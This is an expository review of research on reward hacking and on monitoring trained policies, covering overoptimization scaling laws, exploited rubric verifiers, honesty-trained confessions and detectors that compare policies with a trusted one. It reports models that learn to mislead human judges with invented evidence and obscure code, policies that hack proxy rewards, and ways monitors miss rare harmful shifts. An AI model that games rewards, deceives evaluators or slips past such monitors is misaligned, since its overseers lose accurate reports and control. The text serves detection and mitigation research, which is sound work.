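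Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that this kind of overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The score on a finite sample is a proxy for the score on everything else. Fresh judgements on the chosen checkpoint remove the error. But if the team also changes the reward model or the training settings whenever approval falls, and does so for months, it gradually fits the whole project to 200 questions and a few judges. The team can use one set of questions and judges to guide these decisions, but should keep another unused until the model is final.

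Putting the judgements into training has a larger effect. Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, including some with summaries from policies trained on the previous reward model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes projected audit correction, which uses correctness labels from audits of some responses to adjust the training update. In simple simulated problems, it reduced hacking and increased correctness. Both are good uses of human labels, but the team then needs new labels to find out whether the correction worked.

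### When people began to prefer the earlier summaries

The summarisation project is an early demonstration that reward and human approval can diverge in language models. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on labellers' choices, then trained a range of policies against it. They varied how hard each policy optimised by changing the strength of a penalty on its KL divergence from the starting policy, which measures how much the two policies' probability distributions over text differ. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those supplied by the posts' writers.

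With light optimisation against the reward model, labellers liked the summaries more. With further optimisation, they liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher predicted preference went with lower actual preference. The reward model was trained on relatively few comparisons from a narrow range of summaries, and the later policies wrote summaries outside that range.

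ROUGE, an older automatic measure that scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary, failed in a similar way. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from a model that had only imitated human examples, but on about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from the policy trained on human feedback. A team that validated ROUGE only before training would have missed this drop.

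### Replacing the judges with a model

Human judgements are too expensive for measuring this curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model, which none of the policies had trained on.

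They used two methods of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. In both formulas $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores fell more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

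Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak gold score at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and at $e$ times the peak distance for reinforcement learning, or 4 and about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. If the formula holds that far, a reinforcement learning run that stops somewhat late still keeps much of its gain.

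The study also helps to interpret a gap between reward and approval. Suppose the proxy score $\hat{x}$ is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x} \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true score, each extra point of proxy reward brings only 0.8 points of true reward. True reward still rises, so with any noisy proxy we would expect approval to rise more slowly than reward, but not to fall. Gao and colleagues think the falls in their experiments happen mainly because the policy reaches responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

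A KL penalty is the usual defence. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says training needs such regularisation because the reward is only a proxy. In Gao and colleagues' setup, however, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given amount of preference data lets a policy go. In their simplified model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any one prompt makes a fraction $p$ of them relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they prove that the expected gain in true reward is at most

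$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

While $K$ is smaller than the logarithm, only more optimisation can help. Once $K$ is larger, the limit rises only with more data, and slowly. With $p = 1$, going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million raises it by about 40%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. A team with little preference data should therefore expect approval to level off early and place its first checkpoints early too.

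Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted those preferences well.

A gold model can score every checkpoint at low cost and without the fatigue that affects human raters. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between what people label as good and what they actually want.

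### Rubrics: a training verifier against independent judges

Answers in medicine or science often can't be checked by running a test, so many teams now train on rubrics. A rubric lists weighted criteria for one question, such as "states the maximum daily dose". A language model, called the training verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight.

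Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared such a verifier with judges not used in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test questions in its domain. The training verifier and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

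Their main measure, the exploitation rate, is the weighted share of new credits that all three panel members reject. A new credit is a criterion that the training verifier credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one.

| Training verifier | Domain | Agreement with panel before training | New credits rejected by panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
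| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Models of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. Although agreement was 83% before training, by the end most of the medical policy's added reward came from the other 17%, or from errors that the original sample didn't contain.

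The exploitation rate can also rise for a less worrying reason. Even a policy that has stopped changing will gain some mistaken credits between checkpoints because its sampled answers vary, and these mistakes make up a larger share of new credits as real improvements become rarer. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark whose rubrics physicians wrote, gives better evidence of harm. Under the weak verifier, its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of what training had gained. Under the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

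The 53,447 mistaken credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases the verifier accepted part of a compound requirement, such as a dose without the duration the criterion also required. In 35% it credited something the answer had only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The proportions hardly differed between the two verifiers, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes.

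### When the rubric itself leaves something out

Applying the rubric correctly did not ensure better answers overall. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier against those from the original model. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

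A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. A policy can earn most of the reward by adding material, and the medical answers under the strong verifier grew to 2.8 times their original length.

However, the size of the reversal depends on the judging instructions. The prompt without the rubric instructed judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Judges with that instruction will penalise long answers more than judges without it. Anyone who repeats the comparison should write the instructions before seeing any answers and test more than one version.

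The panel is also not a human judge. On answers that medical and science experts had marked, the panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 for agreement with the experts (macro-F1, where 100 is perfect). The strong training verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, did as well, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected may be the panel's own mistakes. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5, which makes its results easier to trust. Each configuration also ran only once.

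Judging every criterion with three large models is expensive, and Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled ten answers to each question, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This drop in probability shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, the drop was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the training reward kept rising until near the end. A team could use this measure to decide which checkpoints to send to human judges.

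Two other projects build the true answer into the experiment. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed in which researchers plant known biases in the judge and watch when a policy starts to exploit them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses access rules written as code, so a program can determine exactly whether a decision is right and whether the reasons for it are right. Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against seven verifiers, each with one deliberate fault, while the exact program scored every response. They could therefore measure the gap between the verifier's reward and the exact score at every step, without sampling error. The method only works where an exact check exists, and in those cases a team could simply train on that check.

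### When the judges are fooled too

The main objection to held-out approval is that human approval is itself a proxy. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A second group of people watching from the same angle would have approved as well. A trick that works on the reward model may also work on people whose judgements stay out of training, because the reward model learned from people with the same weaknesses.

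Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness.

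The researchers trained two language models, each with 7 billion parameters. For the questions, they used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

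Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, and ten students judged the programs. They had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 minutes for each program, and they earned more when they were right. They never saw the same question twice and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
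|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote, even though the judges spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. A team relying only on approval would have seen it rise with the reward and concluded that training was going well.

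The extent to which this result applies elsewhere depends on the judges. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The judges had 3 minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the argument. Their error rate was already above 40% before the model was trained, and in one run it ended above 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Wen and colleagues did not test judges with more time or different levels of skill. They found that a model trained directly on correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong, so the cause seems to be the faulty reward rather than training itself.

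The experiment also suggests how to keep the check reliable. The team can include some questions whose answers it knows and track how often judges approve wrong answers to them at each checkpoint. If that rate rises, the approval curve overstates the policy's quality and needs correcting. Judges should also have enough time to verify an answer, or the team should use fewer questions and pay experts to examine each answer. A fall in approval is still informative even with weak judges, because a policy that is getting better at persuading them would probably raise approval.

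### Asking the model to report on itself

A judge who sees only the output may miss a shortcut that the model could have described. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a separate "confession" after their main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for the confession depends on its honesty and is decoupled from task performance. If admitting a shortcut reduced the task reward, training would encourage the model to conceal it.

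According to the same summary, the confessions had a low false-negative rate, meaning that they seldom left out misbehaviour that had occurred. That rate doesn't show how often a model confesses to something it didn't do. Experimenters can also measure the false-negative rate only in cases where they already know that the model misbehaved, so it may be different for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test.

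Unlike an outside judge's verdict, a confession comes from the policy itself, and training rewards it. That reward depends on a judgment of whether the confession is honest, and if the judgment is faulty, the policy can learn to write confessions that only look honest. A team should therefore check a sample of confessions against the trajectories and keep the results out of training.

Training the confession can also affect the main answer, because both come from the same network. *Split Personality Training* tries to avoid this by training a small set of added weights to do the honest reporting, and switching them off while the model does its task. The paper also describes Self-Report Fine-Tuning, in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests, which is some evidence that the habit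 carries over to new situations.

Even an honest confession covers only what the model recognises as a fault. The model that walked onto the shutdown tile in Çağatan and Zhao's puzzle mistook the tile for an object to collect, so an honest confession would not have mentioned the mistake.

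## Comparing behaviour with a trusted policy

Software compares a new policy with a trusted one, which people have verified as acceptable, and measures how far the new policy departs from it. A large departure is a reason to inspect the new policy's runs, even if nobody has guessed what the fault might be. A human judge or a model that reports on itself, by contrast, has to detect a fault before reporting it.

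Pan and colleagues proposed this check because they found that reward hacking can appear suddenly in larger networks with no sign of it in smaller ones.

### Why smaller models give no warning

In each environment, Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Four of the five proxies that lowered true reward did so abruptly at a particular network size, where the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. They call this a phase transition, the physics term for changes such as freezing. One of the four is the proxy in the merge example, which led to the parked car.

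Another example comes from a simulated epidemic. Each day the policy tightens, loosens or keeps the current social-distancing rules, which have five levels of severity. The true reward includes health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy leaves out political cost. Larger policies tightened the rules much earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, which earned a high proxy reward. But it also imposed strict rules while hospitals were still quiet, and the political cost of doing so lowers the true reward.

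Suppose a team trains traffic policies with 4, 16 and 64 hidden units and finds that their true reward is steady. Extrapolating from those three results, the team would expect a good result at 256 units. If policies start parking the car at some size between 64 and 256 units, the team can't predict this from the trend, because none of the measured policies parked. Nor can the team detect the problem from the proxy reward, which rises at the transition. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to make a larger model safe, and that someone has to examine how the larger model behaves.

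### The detector, step by step

Their benchmark, Polynomaly, supplies a trusted policy and a collection of unknown ones, and asks a detector to separate the acceptable policies from the problematic ones without seeing the true reward. Their own detectors work like this:

1. Run the unknown policy several times: five runs in traffic, 32 in the epidemic.
2. Pause at regular intervals and note the current state. In traffic this happens every 10 steps of a 270-step run, and in the epidemic at each of 200 steps.
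3. Record $P$, the probabilities that the unknown policy gives to its possible actions in that state, and $Q$, the probabilities that the trusted policy gives in the same state.
4. Compute a distance between $P$ and $Q$.
5. Combine the distances into one anomaly score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

During these runs, the software looks up what the trusted policy would do in situations that the unknown policy has reached, but never lets the trusted policy control anything.

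One of the distances is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It averages the two distributions to get $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$ and measures how far each of them is from that average:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad \text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{M(a)}$$

For a simple case, suppose a car can only brake or accelerate. The unknown policy brakes with probability 0.9 and the trusted policy with probability 0.5, so $P = (0.9, 0.1)$, $Q = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $M = (0.7, 0.3)$. Then

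$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.116, \qquad \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M) = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.3} \approx 0.087$$

and their average is about 0.102 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Two identical distributions have a distance of 0, and two that never choose the same action have a distance of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. (In the traffic simulator the action is a continuous acceleration, so an integral replaces the sum.)

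The other distance, which Pan and colleagues call Hellinger, is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_a (\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)})^2$ and runs from 0 to 1. In the braking example it is 0.106. Many textbooks define the distance as the square root of this expression, which would be 0.325 here. Anyone repeating the benchmark should use the same form as Pan and colleagues, because taking the root before averaging can change which policy has the higher mean.

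The choice between mean and range matters more than the choice of distance. A 270-step traffic run gives 27 distances. Compare a policy that nearly matches the trusted one except at a single moment with a policy that always differs a little:

| Distances in one run | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 26 at 0.02 and one at 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.48 |
| 27 at 0.05 | 0.050 | 0 |

The policy with the steady difference looks more suspicious when judged by the mean, but normal when judged by the range. Neither statistic is right in general, because a fault can consist of one decisive wrong move or of a slight bias at every step. The range is also zero for any policy that differs from the trusted one by the same amount at every step, even if that amount is enormous.

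### How well the detectors did

The benchmark has five tasks. Three use the highway merge with different faulty proxies, one uses a highway that narrows from four lanes to one, and one uses the epidemic. The last three columns give each detector's AUROC.

| Task | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
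| Merge, wrong scope | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, wrong concept | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong concept | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

These percentages are imprecise because they are based on few policies. In the top row, seven problematic and three acceptable policies make 21 pairs, and the detector ordered 17 of them correctly (81.0%). Ranking the ten policies at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The 88.1% in the epidemic is stronger evidence, with 37 of 42 pairs in the right order, which random ranking would match about 1% of the time. But it is also one of the three highest of the fifteen figures, so it may be partly due to luck.

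On the same epidemic task, the mean Jensen-Shannon detector ordered only 19 of 42 pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. One possible reason is that the policies disagree mainly on the few days when one of them tightens the rules early, and averaging over 200 days hides those disagreements. Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Each detector scores below 60% on at least one task. The three detectors average 68%, 72% and 73% over the five tasks. Picking the best detector for each task would raise the average to 81%, but that requires labelled policies, so a team with a new policy and no true reward would not know which detector to use.

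The labels probably make the task easier than it would be in practice. One of the paper's authors labelled each policy by comparing its average true reward with that of the others, and the benchmark leaves out the policies this person found ambiguous. A real team would also have to judge those policies, which are likely to be the hardest.

The paper also reports F-1 scores, which combine precision with the share of problematic policies caught. F-1 is inflated for any detector when most of the test policies are problematic, and some of the reported scores are no higher than flagging every policy would give. On the merge with wrong weights, the best F-1 for all three detectors is 0.824. Flagging all ten policies gives a precision of 0.7 and catches every problematic one, so its F-1 is also $2 \times 0.7 \times 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.824$. The range detector's best scores on the wrong-scope merge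 and the bottleneck, 0.720 and 0.857, also equal the scores from flagging everything.

### Better policies that look strange, harmful ones that look normal

A policy can differ from the trusted one by being worse or by being better, and the distance between them doesn't show which.

In the traffic experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy trained on the true reward incurred well under half the commuting penalty of human-like driving. It could only do that by driving differently from people, so a detector that used human-like driving as its standard could well flag it. The same can happen in Polynomaly. For the merge task with average speed as the proxy, the trusted policy is a network with one hidden layer of only four units. Sixteen of the 23 policies compared with it are acceptable, and the larger ones may differ from it simply because they drive more skilfully. Each false alarm has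 to be reviewed, and if there are many, the team will stop reading the flags.

The opposite error, in which a harmful policy scores low, is more dangerous. It can happen because the detector compares the policy's action with what the trusted policy would do in the current state, without accounting for how that state arose. If the car has been standing on the ramp for a minute beside dense traffic, the trusted policy, placed in that state, might also wait for a gap. The distances for that minute would then be small, although the trusted policy would have merged long before. Its action might instead be arbitrary, since nothing in its training resembled this state. Either effect could help explain why both mean detectors were close to chance on this task.

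Small differences can also add up. Suppose that at each step a policy can take an irreversible action, and that the trusted policy takes it with probability 1% and the new policy with probability 2%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between their action distributions is only about 0.0009 nats. After 50 steps, though, the trusted policy has taken the action in about 40% of runs and the new policy in about 64%. The divergence between the distributions of their final states is about 0.029 nats, over 30 times larger.

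### Comparing the states that policies reach

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare where policies go as well as what they do there. Their tool is the occupancy measure, the share of its time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{s_t = s,\, a_t = a\}\Big]$$

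Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1. For any reward function $R(s,a)$, a policy's discounted average reward is $\sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a) R(s,a)$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore get the same discounted average reward under any such function, including a true reward that nobody has specified. Similar action probabilities do not guarantee this.

In a simulation of a diabetes patient, the proxy reward puts heavy weight on the cost of insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less of it than the base policy, the ordinary policy used for comparison. The two policies' doses look alike at any one moment, but under the trained policy the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range over time, which is obvious when glucose levels are compared.

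Laidlaw and colleagues proved a limit on how much harm can hide behind a given difference in occupancy. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward in the states and actions that the base policy visits. Let $\Delta$ be the new policy's gain in average reward over the base policy, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

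where $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) is a measure of distance between the two occupancy measures. It is the average, over what the new policy does, of $\mu_{\text{new}}/\mu_{\text{base}} - 1$.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. With both rewards in standard units, the remainder has variance $1 - r^2$ under the base policy. Moving to the new policy raises the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. If the proxy's average rises by more than that, the true reward's average must have risen too.

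Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the proxy has risen by 1.6 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the remainder can account for up to $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ of the gain, so the true reward has risen by at least $(1.6 - 1.2)/0.8 = 0.5$ standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 16, the remainder can account for up to 2.4, which is more than the whole gain, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the true reward has risen at all. A proxy gain of this size is therefore reassuring only if the policy has stayed close to familiar situations.

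To use this bound, a team needs to estimate $r$ by measuring the true reward on at least some of the base policy's behaviour. The bound also requires that the new policy never does anything that the base policy would never do. No comparable result is possible for distances between actions. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed environments in which a policy raises the proxy by more than any given penalty on action distance and still lowers the true reward.

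### Estimating the distance from recorded runs

Nobody can write down the occupancy measure of a complex policy directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio between two of them with a discriminator, a small network trained to classify whether a state and action came from the new policy or the base policy. They train it on equal numbers of runs from each. If it assigns a 90% probability to the new policy, that state and action are about nine times as common under the new policy as under the base policy. Averaging the ratios over the new policy's runs and subtracting one gives an estimate of $\chi^2$. In the diabetes simulator, the discriminator's output closely matched the exact values.

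A few extreme ratios can dominate the average, so their method trims the top and bottom 1% before computing it, which keeps training stable. A monitor would need to change this step, because the trimmed moments include those that the base policy would hardly ever produce, and a person looking for reward hacking should read those first.

The experiments used these distances as penalties during training to keep the policy near the base policy. They did not test the distances as detectors, so the evidence for using them as monitors is indirect. The table gives the median true reward across five training runs at the best penalty strength found, and higher is better. The diabetes and merge figures are in thousands.

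| | Diabetes | Epidemic | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| Penalty on actions (KL) | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
| Penalty on states and actions ($\chi^2$) | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

In the diabetes simulator, the penalty on actions prevented disaster but brought no improvement over the base policy, while the penalty on states and actions achieved most of the possible gain. In the merge, both penalties worked well. Human drivers almost never choose the action needed to park on a ramp, so comparing actions is enough to discourage it. The case for comparing states is strongest where a harmful outcome builds up from many small choices.

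### Choosing the trusted policy

The trusted policy determines what counts as abnormal, so a poor choice undermines every later comparison. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw suggests thinking of the trusted policy as the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward. For example, an engineer who chose average speed as a proxy was presumably picturing ordinary drivers, so ordinary driving is a sensible standard.

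In his experiments, the researchers trained the base policies by imitation. For traffic they imitated a standard model of human driving, for the epidemic a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used, and for diabetes a conventional insulin controller that its designers had tuned. None of these required an agent trained on the true reward. Pan and colleagues instead used small and medium-sized policies from the same training process, because smaller networks had reached a reasonable true reward without hacking. This works for a benchmark, where the true reward is available to check those policies. A team without the true reward would have to check the small policy by other means, such as held-out approval from people who watch its runs.

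A weak trusted policy causes more false alarms, because good policies differ from it. A trusted policy that chooses almost uniformly among its actions causes missed detections. For example, a policy that always brakes is only 0.216 nats from a trusted policy that brakes or accelerates with equal probability, but 0.693 nats from one that always accelerates. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024), a paper on noticing when another agent changes strategy, also reports that departures from a nearly uniform policy are hard to detect, especially in short runs.

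Someone also has to decide what behaviour is acceptable. Pan and colleagues used the diabetes simulator too, with the patient's expected costs as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. Larger policies protected the patient better from dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that total costs rose, which Pan and colleagues counted as a fall in true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues treated health as the true goal and insulin cost as the proxy. A policy that uses a lot of insulin could therefore be unacceptable by Pan's standard but acceptable by Laidlaw's.

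Before using a trusted policy for comparison, a team can measure its distance from a few other policies that people have accepted. These distances show how much harmless variation to expect. If policies known to be bad are no farther from the trusted policy, distance from it cannot distinguish them from acceptable ones.

### When only recordings exist

The Polynomaly detectors need the action probabilities of both policies, but sometimes a team has only a log of what the unknown policy did. The method in the 2024 paper on changing opponents handles this case by keeping a running error that grows when the trusted policy would seldom choose the observed actions. It raises an alarm when the error passes a threshold. This method still requires access to the trusted policy, but not to the unknown one.

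*A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) works with a single policy. It records the network's internal features in normal operation and flags states whose features lie far from the usual ones. This suits problems such as a failing camera on a robot. To detect reward hacking, engineers have to fit the detector to states from the trusted policy. If they fit it to the policy they suspect, it learns the states produced by hacking as part of normal operation. For example, if a car parked in every run, the detector would treat parking as normal.

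In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested a broader set of detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments. One detector learns which sequences of three actions are common in normal episodes and flags episodes whose sequences are unusually rare. Others check for odd patterns in the reward, implausible scores or unauthorised access to the code that computes the reward. Together, the six detectors reached 78.4% precision and caught 81.7% of the hacking.

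Three experts labelled 2,156 of the study's episodes and agreed well. The study counted each of the other 13,091 as hacking if at least three of its own six detectors flagged it. Measuring the detectors against those labels would be circular, as Shihab and colleagues acknowledge, and they calculate precision and recall only on the experts' episodes. The experts found hacking in 21.3% of these, so the reported precision and recall imply that the detectors flagged about 6% of acceptable episodes. If only 1% of episodes involved hacking, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of roughly 12%.

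Two of the six detectors also need the true reward. One compares the ratio of proxy to true reward with its usual value, and the other tracks the correlation between them. The experts assigned 71% of the hacking they found to the two categories that these detectors target. Neither detector would work when nobody can observe the true reward, which is when a trusted policy is most useful. The study does not report how well the other four would perform together.

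The paper also gives the combined AUROC as 0.808 in one place and 0.863 in another. Akter, Shihab and Sharma revised it in January 2026 as *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The new abstract reports the same 2,156 episodes, 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall, but for a different method. This method makes controlled changes to an input and checks whether the score responds to content or to exploitable features such as formatting. Two different methods are unlikely to produce results that match to a tenth of a percent. Until someone explains the match or repeats the experiment, the figures are weak evidence for either method.

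In the original study, hacking emerged gradually during training in 67% of cases, over more than 200 episodes, and appeared within 10 to 20 episodes in 24%. It is unclear from the paper which labels these percentages come from. If they are roughly right, comparing checkpoints with a trusted policy will often reveal hacking while it is still developing, but in a sizeable minority of cases it could begin and become established between two checks.

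### Tracking a language model's distance from its reference

Engineers who train language models already measure a distance of this kind. The trusted policy's place is taken by a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and the distance is the KL divergence. For each response $y$ that the trained model writes to a prompt $x$, software computes

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

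and averages the results over many responses. A sudden rise tells the team that the model has started writing in a way the reference model would find improbable. The number costs almost nothing, because many training methods compute it anyway as part of their penalty.

When a model writes a single reply, comparing its actions with the trusted policy's avoids a weakness that this comparison has in other settings. Each word is an action, and the state is the text so far. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the KL divergence between actions then equals the one between occupancy measures, because only one sequence of words leads to any given text. The equality generally does not hold when the model uses tools or talks with a user, because what happens next also depends on the model's environment. A slightly higher chance of running one destructive command, for example, barely changes the model's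 text but can have large effects on that environment.

Even for plain replies, the average can miss a small but harmful shift. If the reference model opens 5% of its answers with a greeting and the trained model always does, this adds $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats to the KL divergence on every prompt. Now suppose that on one prompt in a thousand, the reference model gives dangerous medical advice 1% of the time and the trained model gives it 90% of the time. This adds about 3.8 nats on those prompts but only 0.0038 when averaged over all prompts, so the greeting raises the average nearly 800 times as much as the dangerous advice.

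The $\chi^2$ divergence responds more strongly than KL to rare departures. KL counts a response that has become a thousand times more probable as $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, while $\chi^2$ counts it as nearly 1,000. In this example, the greeting alone gives a $\chi^2$ of 19, and the dangerous advice raises it to 20.6, an increase of 8% compared with about 0.1% for KL. However, the increase only shows up if the sample includes an affected prompt, and there is an 82% chance that 200 random prompts include none.

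Laidlaw and colleagues found some experimental evidence for the difference, again from training penalties. They trained a small language model against a weak reward model five times with each penalty, then had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with those of the starting model. At the best penalty strength, the runs with $\chi^2$ won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The runs with KL had a median of 51.5%, but one hacked its reward despite the penalty and won only 12%. Five runs per penalty is a small sample, and the study doesn't establish whether monitoring KL would have exposed the run that hacked its reward.

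Distance from the reference model also does not reveal faults that the reference model already had. Few teams verify a starting model in the way that Pan and colleagues' definition of a trusted policy requires. A model that cheats on coding tests before training can keep cheating while its distance from the reference stays at zero.

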